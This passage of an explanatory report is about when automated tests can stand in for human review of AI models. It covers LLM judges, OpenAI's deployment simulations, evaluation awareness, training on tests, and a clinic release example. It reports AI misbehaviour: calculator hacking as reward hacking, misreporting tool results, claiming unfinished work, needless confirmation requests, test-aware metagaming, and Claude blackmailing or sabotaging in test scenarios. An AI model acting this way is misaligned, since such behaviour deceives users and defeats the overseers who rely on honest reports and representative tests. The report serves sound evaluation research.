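A simpler method may also provide much of the saving. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted outputs into ten groups by the judge's score and used human labels for the same share of each group. They then averaged the labels, weighting each group by its size. In their main tests, which used labels for a quarter of the outputs, adding the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%.

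Concentrating the labels in some groups sometimes helped more, but it could also make the estimate worse when the judge was confident about outputs on which the human labels varied. The shop would run this risk if it read every flagged conversation and hardly any of the others.

### Can a model replace a human rater?

These methods keep people involved in every evaluation. A team may instead want to know whether it can hand the labelling over to a model. Calderon and colleagues' *alternative annotator test* asks whether the model is a good enough substitute for one more human rater:

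1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 outputs, and the model labels them too.
2. The team leaves out one person at a time. For each output, it checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. It calculates how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model.
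4. The model beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some version of the instructions. But when the allowance, ε, was above 0.3, every model passed on nearly every dataset, and when it was below 0.05, almost none did. An allowance of 0.2 may be reasonable for a research dataset but too generous for a fault that should block a release.

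If the shop relies on a single expert, a variant of the test checks whether the model or non-experts match the expert better.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a successor, *AltRA-Test*, for datasets in which different people label different items. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default the model passes if the evidence shows that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. About 100 items were often enough.

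With one standard prompting method, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When each model could use the best of up to five methods, the number rose to 95, although extra attempts also give a model more chances to pass by luck. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on datasets about persuasion or loneliness. Close agreement among people doesn't guarantee that a model will find a task easy, since the human raters of loneliness agreed very closely.

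One image dataset had known correct answers, so it could be used to check the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

A pass is weak evidence when the human raters barely agree with each other. Omar and colleagues found that a model answering at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, and they recommend agreement of at least 0.2. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) says model ratings alone may be acceptable for well-defined, low-stakes questions, but keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety assessment and mental health.

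Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their basic test can pass a model that always gives the same answer, which is also a problem when failures are rare. In one dataset, 89% of summaries received the top score for consistency, so a judge that gave every summary the top score would tie with the human raters most of the time and pass the test. A grader that marked every conversation from the shop as a pass would tie even more often, because 99.9% of them contain no premature cancellation notice.

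Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to outputs with rare labels, so that each label counts equally. But this only works if the sample contains some failures, and 100 random conversations have a 90% chance of containing none. The shop would have to add known failures to the sample to test whether the model can recognise them.

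## Do test results predict behaviour after release?

Even with perfect graders, a test suite shows only how the assistant behaved during the tests. The assistant may behave differently with customers for three reasons. The test messages may not resemble the ones customers send. The model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. And the developers may have tuned the model to the tests, improving its score but not its other behaviour.

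A developer can find out how much this matters by forecasting failure rates and comparing them with what happens after the release. In June 2026 OpenAI published such a comparison for its GPT-5 series. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
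2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grader's instructions for each kind, and count the replies it flags. The flagged share is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

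The shop could do this when its supplier offers a new model. The model would answer last month's messages, so nobody would have to invent any, and it would use a copy of the order database to avoid cancelling real orders. The audit can also reveal a fault for which no test exists, as was the case with sycophancy when OpenAI released its GPT-4o update.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and chats with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and the other nine included inventing facts and claiming to have finished work the model hadn't done.

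Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, because the researchers applied the method to the earlier models in retrospect. They registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the second set.

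### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI already had a test for release decisions that used real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. These deliberately hard prompts cover nine of the 20 categories of misbehaviour. Across three changes of model, that gives 27 cases in which both methods could be used to predict whether a category would become more or less common.

In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of these, and the hard prompts did so in 7. In the other 14 cases, where the rate changed less, the simulation was right in 8 and the hard prompts in 9, little better than chance.

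Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism. None of the four models had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not show any change. In real traffic, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay the same. They had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate. It came closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the actual counts.

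Some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies, show why the overall verdict was so mixed:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
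| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A team that assumed no change would not have anticipated that false reports about tools would triple. But it would have been much closer on invented facts than the simulation, which predicted that they would halve.

The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that factor in all 11. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

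OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but any sensible forecast would correlate strongly because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that rates would not change.

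The evidence that simulation predicts exact rates better than hard prompts do is also fairly weak. Simulation was closer in six of the nine shared categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues reached this result after correcting an error they found once they had seen the outcomes, so they don't treat it as confirmation. With the forecasts they had registered before the release, p was 0.13.

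All these comparisons use the rate at which a grader flags replies. The same grader produces the forecast and the later measurement, so the two can agree even if many of the flags are wrong. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier reports, but if a grader wrongly flagged only 4 acceptable replies in 100,000, those errors would still account for most of the measured rate of extremism.

### Calculator hacking

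The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4. This is when the model uses its web browsing tool to do a sum, which may be correct, but acts as though it had searched for something. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, where a model learns to earn credit in training without doing what the credit was meant to encourage.

The method's best result was finding calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knows of in this ChatGPT traffic. The automated audit found it when the researchers simulated the GPT-5.1 release in retrospect, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release.

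Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind of misalignment. They concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 conversations per 100,000, assuming that the audit notices anything that appears at least ten times. Results for one fairly common behaviour provide little evidence about what such an audit would miss.

To find out why some forecasts were so wrong, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 through the simulation again, using its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, so any gap had to come from the set-up. Comparing these results with those from the older GPT-5.2 conversations showed how much the change in users' messages mattered.

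The set-up caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect set-up, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this.

Changes in users' messages can still matter. The typical difference between weeks for the same model was larger than the typical difference between successive models, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks. Replaying only the most recent conversations may therefore work better than the study's approach of sampling from a longer period.

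### Simulating the tools

A model that acts through tools is harder to simulate, because its next step depends on what the tools return. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session. If an unreleased model made those calls on live systems, it could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model tried to tell the real continuation of a session from a simulated one. With basic imitation, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool calls and read-only network services. A different judge might still notice differences, because the researchers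 tuned the imitation against this one over eight rounds, although they also strengthened the judge.

OpenAI has continued to use simulations of this kind. In one with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Sify.

The shop's tools are simpler, but to replay old messages the shop would need the order records as they stood when each message arrived. If it replayed "Where is my parcel?" against today's database, the records would show the parcel as already delivered.

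### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

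Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. Most forecasts were useful only as rough estimates, since the 95% range of their errors extended to a factor of 11. But the old conversations brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. This is encouraging because the behaviour didn't exist when people wrote those messages.

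Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks than for the other kinds. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, so they give a model little opportunity to misreport a long piece of work.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment categories only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, because a model's uncertainty is hard to detect from a confident answer alone.

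A new shop with no past conversations could use public ones, such as those in WildChat, to look for general faults like invented facts. It would learn little about cancellations, because few WildChat users are trying to cancel an order.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers, or worse if it treats its actions as having no real consequences. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was a test, looked for reasoning about being in an alignment test, and looked for *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the model.

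| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The replayed conversations consist almost entirely of real text, so it makes sense that they look real. The conventional tests were often recognisable as tests from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. The shop could easily fix some of this by giving its test messages the spelling mistakes and missing details found in its customers' messages.

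The capability tests also show that a model that doesn't mention being tested may still be able to recognise a test. GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test while working on the capability tests, but it classified nearly all of them as tests when asked.

Many language models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The models' AUC for telling them apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

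How realistic a conversation seemed also depended partly on which model wrote the assistant's side. All the judges tended to see Claude's conversations as more realistic, and replacing up to nine of the most recent messages didn't remove the difference. If the shop switches to another company's model, it will be replaying conversations started by a model with a different style, which may affect how real they seem.

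Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

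Other evidence suggests that recognising a test has a real but limited effect on a model's behaviour. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of an experiment that suppressed the model's internal signals of being tested. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, while other results changed little. Its ordinary test results may therefore have been slightly too favourable. Alternatively, suspicion may help the model recognise misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real request.

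Developers treat the problem as unsolved in recent system cards, the reports they publish with their models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions much more often than earlier models did that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Measured rates of test awareness don't rise steadily from one model to the next. Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found spoken awareness of alignment tests in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol, and later found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. A drop could mean that a model suspects tests less often, or that it mentions them less often. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined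 to give an alignment assessment because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

For the shop, whether the model can detect a test probably matters less than the difference between test messages and real ones. If the shop's assistant cancels the wrong order because it misread "the blue one", detecting the test may not help it read better. Test detection is a greater concern for behaviour that a model can hide during tests, such as deceiving a user.

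### Training on the tests

A team can fit a system to its tests without training a model. If the shop adds a line to the assistant's instructions whenever a test fails, it will eventually have an instruction for every situation in its test suite. The pass rate will be high, but the shop won't know whether the assistant handles other situations any better.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, trained BERT on part of the HateCheck suite, each time holding back one test, one targeted group or one whole class of tests. BERT improved on the tests and groups it hadn't seen, but not on unseen classes. For example, training on the other classes didn't help it with negation. It also got worse at classifying ordinary tweets.

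Luz de Araujo and Roth later repeated the experiment with CheckList's suites for three tasks, in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023). Each score below is the harmonic mean of the average pass rate on the suite and performance on ordinary data, so it is low if either one is low. For these scores, they trained BERT first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and tests.

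| Task | No training on tests | Tests like those in training | Held-out tests | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Questions about a text | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

The second column shows the scores a team would see if it trained the model on some cases of each test and checked it on others. On questions about a text, the team would report a 22-point improvement, although the model had hardly improved on unfamiliar tests and had got worse on unfamiliar classes.

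When the second stage of training used only tests, the result could be much worse. The share of ordinary questions that the text-reading model answered exactly right fell from 84.6% to 3.8%, even though it did very well on the suite. Some models trained this way learned to answer with the first word of the text, a full stop or nothing at all. Such an answer passes an invariance test because it never changes. The models still answered properly when a test required it, so the problem didn't show in their results on the suite as a whole.

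Anthropic found a similar problem in Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger and newer model than BERT. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that the model misbehaved in 22% of runs on three tests with fictional scenarios, which gave it an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

The researchers generated thousands of scenarios similar to those in the test and trained the model on replies that resisted the temptation. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test only to 15%. Training on replies that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to 3%, and using a larger set of these replies reduced it to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making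 it much less common.

A different dataset worked better. In it, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice rather than facing the dilemma itself. About 3 million tokens of this data improved results on the three tests as much as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the model trained on it also did best on a broader audit. A low score is therefore more convincing when the training data is very different from the test.

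OpenAI's results are also mixed. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI changed results on tests similar to those documents, but the difference disappeared on less similar tests. In other work, OpenAI rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic conversations and found improvements well beyond the training data. Training can produce general improvements, but a team needs tests it didn't train on to detect them.

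The shop should therefore hold back whole categories of tests, such as all the refund tests, from the people who edit the assistant's instructions. Holding back a few examples from each category would be like reporting only the second column of scores.

### What deliberately hard tests are still needed for

Replaying conversations is a poor way to find very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Extreme-value forecasts can estimate the rates of rarer failures, but only if the sample contains the right kinds of message.

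With a deliberately hard test, the tester creates the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it to turn up. The rate in use has two parts:

failure rate = how often the situation arises × how often the model fails in it

Suppose one customer in a million tries to trick a shop's AI assistant into sending a refund to a stranger's account, and the trick works 40% of the time. A replay of 100,000 conversations would probably contain no such attempt. But if the shop tried the trick in 50 tests, it would work in about 20 of them, and the shop would see the problem immediately.

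Those 50 tests wouldn't show how often the theft will happen. GPT-5.4 produced forbidden violent content in response to 16.9% of OpenAI's hard prompts on that subject, but in only 13.7 of every 100,000 real replies, a difference of more than a thousandfold. Past traffic doesn't show how often people will attempt the trick either, because once one thief discovers that it works, others may copy it and make the situation more common than one in a million.

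Tests drawn from past conversations also cover new abilities poorly. If the shop lets its assistant change delivery addresses for the first time, last month's conversations will contain hardly any requests that test this, so someone has to write them.

Tests that stage high-stakes situations sometimes rank models in nearly the same order as ordinary conversations do. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge how 15 models from four companies replied to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, the tool that stages high-stakes situations, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This may be because behaviour in ordinary chats predicts behaviour in dangerous situations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest another explanation, that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults such as invented facts and excessive compliance. If so, a good overall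 score is not evidence about the rare, severe failures that Petri was built to find.

OpenAI describes its simulation as a complement to hard tests and red-teaming, and still uses both. For GPT-6 Astra, it reported results on difficult requests from real traffic and on attacks by human testers, including severe cases in which no single request was openly harmful.

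## Which conditions must hold before tests replace manual review in a release decision?

A team has to decide separately for each property whether tests can replace manual review, because a program can check some properties and only people can judge others. Suppose a clinic wants an assistant to answer patients' messages. The assistant confirms appointments and handles routine questions, but it must never tell a patient how much medicine to take and has to pass those questions to a nurse. Before the release, a short program compares the appointment dates in the assistant's replies with the booking system, a language model checks the replies for dosage advice, and nurses judge the tone.

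### The conditions and their checks

| Condition | Check that shows it holds | What tests can then take over |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has stated the property precisely | Two people label the same outputs separately and agree | Nothing yet, but the team can write a test |
| A rule can decide the verdict, or people have validated the grader | For a rule, passing and failing examples of each case; for a model, its sensitivity and specificity on held-out human labels | Measurement on the test inputs |
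| The test inputs cover real use | The mix of test messages matches recent messages, including uncommon kinds | Measurement of the failure rate in use |
| The sample is large enough for the tolerated failure rate | The upper bound on the rate is below the limit, after allowing for missed failures and near-duplicates | The routine part of judgement, which is applying a limit that people have set |
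| The tests are fresh | The system does as well on categories its developers never saw as on those they worked with | Measurement for the new release as well as the old one |
| Someone still looks for unnamed faults | A dated record of what people read and which new faults they found | Nothing, because discovery still needs people, although programs can help them search |

Covering real use will probably be the hardest condition for the clinic to meet, because patients' messages are confidential. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar prefer real conversations that the team has permission to read, then help from experts already allowed to see the data, then redacted records. They rank invented messages last and warn that in medicine these often lack the subtlety of real ones. The clinic's nurses already read patients' messages, so they are the obvious people to choose and label the test cases.

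Tests can become less informative because patients start asking about other things, or because developers adjust the assistant until it passes. To guard against the second problem, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five test items to explore, 70–80% to tune the set-up, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. It calls tuning on the items used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

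### The clinic's decision

The clinic receives about 100 messages a day. It decides to tolerate dosage advice in at most 1 reply in 10,000, or about one reply every hundred days. This limit is a medical judgement and can't be derived from test results.

By the rule of three, a perfect grader would have to find no failures in 30,000 outputs to support that limit. The clinic's grader has a sensitivity of 90%, so the number rises to

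n = 3 / (0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 33,000

A year of old messages, about 36,500, is just enough. If the clinic measured sensitivity on only 50 failures, the true sensitivity could be as low as 79%, and the clinic would need about 38,000 outputs to allow for that.

With a specificity of 99%, the grader will also flag about 330 acceptable replies out of 33,000. A pharmacist therefore has to read the flagged replies to confirm that none contains dosage advice, which takes about five and a half hours.

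Two nurses read 200 randomly chosen replies, judge the tone and write down anything else that looks wrong. If a fault affects 1.5% of replies, the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one example (1 − 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), although the nurses still have to notice it.

Suppose the dates are correct, the pharmacist finds no dosage advice, and the nurses approve the tone and find nothing new. The clinic can then release the assistant without anyone having read the other 32,000 or so replies. But the decision would change if any one of the conditions failed:

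| What goes wrong | What the clean dosage result now shows | What the clinic should do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff disagree about whether "follow the label" is dosage advice | Little, because the grader's labels mix two definitions | Settle the definition, relabel and test again |
| The grader catches only half of the new model's dosage advice | A failure rate of at most 1 in 5,500 | Improve the grader or test 60,000 outputs |
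| The old messages include none from parents about their children | Nothing about those messages | Leave parents' messages to the nurses |
| The messages are 33 versions each of 1,000 templates, with a correlation of 0.1 within a template | A failure rate of at most about 1 in 2,400 | Collect more varied messages |
| Developers tuned the assistant on the same messages | That it handles messages it was tuned on | Test it on messages the developers haven't seen |
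| Nobody reads the 200 replies | The same as before, but the assistant might also be ignoring reports of chest pain | Delay the release until someone has read them |

An assistant can also fail a requirement like this when its true failure rate is well under the limit. If the rate were 1 in 20,000, half the clinic's limit, the assistant would have less than a one in four chance of completing the test without a flagged failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance would be about 74%. A failed test therefore means that the clinic lacks the evidence to say the assistant is under the limit, but it doesn't prove that the assistant is over it.

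If the pharmacist confirms a single failure, the upper bound rises to about 1 in 6,300. The clinic would presumably fix the fault, but then the 33,000 outputs would come from a version it no longer plans to release. It would need to test the new version, and it has already used most of a year's messages.

### Rechecking a known fault after a small change

Relying on tests is easiest to justify in regression testing, when a team rechecks a known fault after a small change. Suppose that when patients wrote that one tablet wasn't helping, a clinic's assistant told them to take a second in 1 run out of 20. The clinic fixed this. A month later, it updates the opening hours in the assistant's instructions and wants to know whether the fault has returned.

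If the failure has come back at the old rate, the grader will flag it in about 4.5% of runs (0.05 × 0.9). About 65 runs of those messages give a 95% chance of flagging it at least once, compared with the 33,000 outputs needed to rule out dosage advice in general.

Most of the conditions are also easier to meet when someone has already found and described the fault. The original messages serve as test inputs, and the confirmed failures help to validate the grader. After a small change, patients will probably send the same kinds of message and the grader will probably make the same kinds of mistake. The clinic has also already decided not to accept this fault again, so a program can block the release without anyone's approval. People need to get involved only when the test fails.

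The result applies only to the fault in its known form. The assistant might pass all 65 runs and still give dosage advice to a patient who describes the problem differently.

It can also be hard to tell whether a change is small. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, and the company later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The clinic should therefore test the combined version that patients will use, even if it has tested every change separately.

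A supplier may also change how it runs a model without the clinic noticing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that such changes can degrade a model in ways that are hard to detect from overall results. It advises evaluators to record the model version, provider, code version and settings for every run. Without that record, the clinic might blame its new opening hours for a fault the supplier caused.

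The network also notes that outputs can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. If the clinic has 200 regression tests and each has a 1% chance of failing when nothing is wrong, at least one will fail in 87% of releases. The clinic should rerun a failed test and read the output before looking for a cause. Otherwise, its staff will soon learn to ignore the results.

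*AI Evals* recommends running a test less often, or retiring it, if it keeps passing, especially if it is expensive. That makes sense for a test of whether replies are short enough, but less so for a test for a serious fault that the clinic hopes never to see again, particularly as 65 runs cost very little.

### Automate early or read first?

Anthropic advises writing tests before a system can pass them, which suggests that the clinic should start automating early. It could then run its tests on every change and catch a fault soon after introducing it, when the cause is easiest to find. It could also assess a new model quickly when a supplier offered one.

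Husain and Shankar would rather read outputs first and then automate checks for the faults that recur, partly because of the effort automation takes. A model grader needs labelled examples, weekly maintenance and coordination between developers, managers and experts, so they would build one only for a problem that persists after the obvious fixes. A team that automates too early may spend that effort on faults its system doesn't have.

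Whether the clinic should start with automated tests or manual review depends on the property being checked. The date check takes little effort and has a clear right answer, so it can be in place from the first day. For tone, the nurses should read replies before anyone writes a test, because they may not know what bothers them until they see it.

Errors in dosage advice are the difficult case because detecting them needs an expensive grader and they may be rare. But if a team waits for the error to recur before automating the check, several patients could take the wrong dose. Husain and Shankar already make an exception for clear rules known from the start, and the risk of serious injury seems an even better reason to automate early.

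### What testing can't establish

Some systems need a failure rate far below 1 in 10,000. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines what it would take to demonstrate such a rate for software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors. If the software may fail in only one of a billion ten-hour flights, its average time to failure must be about 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for a single failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years.

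Butler and Finelli examined whether a team could test for a shorter time by fixing each bug and extrapolating from the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and estimated that the program would reach the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

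Combining several separately written programs doesn't avoid the problem either, because Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish that programs fail independently at such low rates. If two programs each fail in 1 case in 100,000, they will both fail in only 1 case in 10 billion if their failures are independent. The clinic would face the same difficulty if it used two graders from different companies, because both might overlook the same indirectly worded dosage advice.

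They do describe an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. The expected test time is

D = RKt / P

where R is the time needed to test one input, K is how many inputs arrive per unit of time, t is the length of the mission and P is the allowed probability of failure. With a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days, compared with 1.14 million years for one that receives ten a second. They warn that this is optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and someone also has to determine whether each answer is right.

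The clinic's assistant is closer to this exception than to a flight controller, since it can answer thousands of test messages in parallel. But the clinic would run out of messages long before it ran out of computing time. Demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in a billion would require about 3.3 billion outputs without a failure, and at 100 messages a day the clinic would take more than 90,000 years to receive enough messages. It could generate messages instead, but then it would have to show that they resemble real ones.

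In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion about the limits of testing. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop also accepts that tests can put an upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but says that in practice the bound isn't low enough for systems such as avionics.

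Even at the clinic's more modest limit, a clean record supports only a weak prediction. If someone starts out thinking every possible failure rate is equally likely and then sees 33,000 correct replies, they should expect about an even chance of at least one failure in the next 33,000.

Measurement can still be useful. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that developers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Developers who could measure it but only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

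When tests can't provide enough evidence, the clinic can limit what the assistant can do. A fixed rule could, for example, hold back any reply that mentions both a medicine and a quantity. A nurse could also approve every reply before it goes out. If the nurse caught nine out of ten replies with dosage advice, the clinic could accept such advice in 1 draft out of 1,000, and about 3,300 test drafts with no dosage advice would support that limit. The clinic should also measure how many bad drafts the nurse catches, because the nurse would have to stay that alert while reading hundreds of acceptable drafts for each bad one.

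Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws the same distinction between helping a person and replacing one. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist someone who checks its work, but not to act alone.

### What official guidance says

The Princeton researchers were responding to AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It still appears to be a draft, and the international network's July 2026 guidance links to that version. Among other things, NIST asked the public when automated evaluations are more or less useful than other methods, so the agency evidently considered the question open.

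Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that, according to the draft, automated benchmarks are most suitable for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They are less effective when the task is subjective or changing, or when a person is part of the process. By these criteria, the clinic's date check is a good candidate for automation and tone is a poor one. Under the draft, evaluators should also document how they will use the results, report their uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested.

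Researchers at Princeton University want the final version to give more weight to reliability. They tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, usually with five attempts at each task. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. They recommend making repeated runs a basic requirement and reporting the worst outcomes and the severity of failures. The clinic would then report the worst reply as well as how many replies failed.

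The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mainly covers tests of what models can do. It leaves out tests of how models tend to behave and the interpretation of results, so the clinic can't use it to decide how many dosage failures are too many. According to the guidance, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that their results carry over to real conditions.

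Two other NIST projects are closer to the clinic's problem because they combine several kinds of evidence. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), a draft that was open for comment until 6 October, describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. In an earlier pilot, NIST (2025) combined model tests, red-teaming and field testing, and collected expert judgements and the impressions of people who tried the systems.

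### Releasing in stages

A staged release lets a team look for faults in real use while few people are exposed to them. OpenAI described such a process in May 2025 for updates to ChatGPT's models. After tests and expert checks, a small number of users try the update before everyone gets it. The company then monitors the model so that it can restore the previous version if necessary.

As part of that process, OpenAI already tested its models for invented facts and deception, but it used the results more to track overall progress than to block a launch. After the GPT-4o failure, it planned an optional "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would try the model and give direct feedback.

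By the time of GPT-5.4 in 2026, OpenAI's researchers were also checking their replay-based forecasts against real use. This can reveal test errors that a team would probably miss if it watched only for complaints.

The clinic could start by having nurses approve every reply, then let the assistant answer 10% of messages directly for a month. In those 300 or so messages, a fault that affects 1% of replies would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Much rarer faults would probably not appear. The main benefit is that a fault affecting 2% of replies would reach about six patients that month, instead of the 60 it would reach if the assistant answered every message. The clinic must also keep enough nurses available to take over the messages again if it reverses the release.

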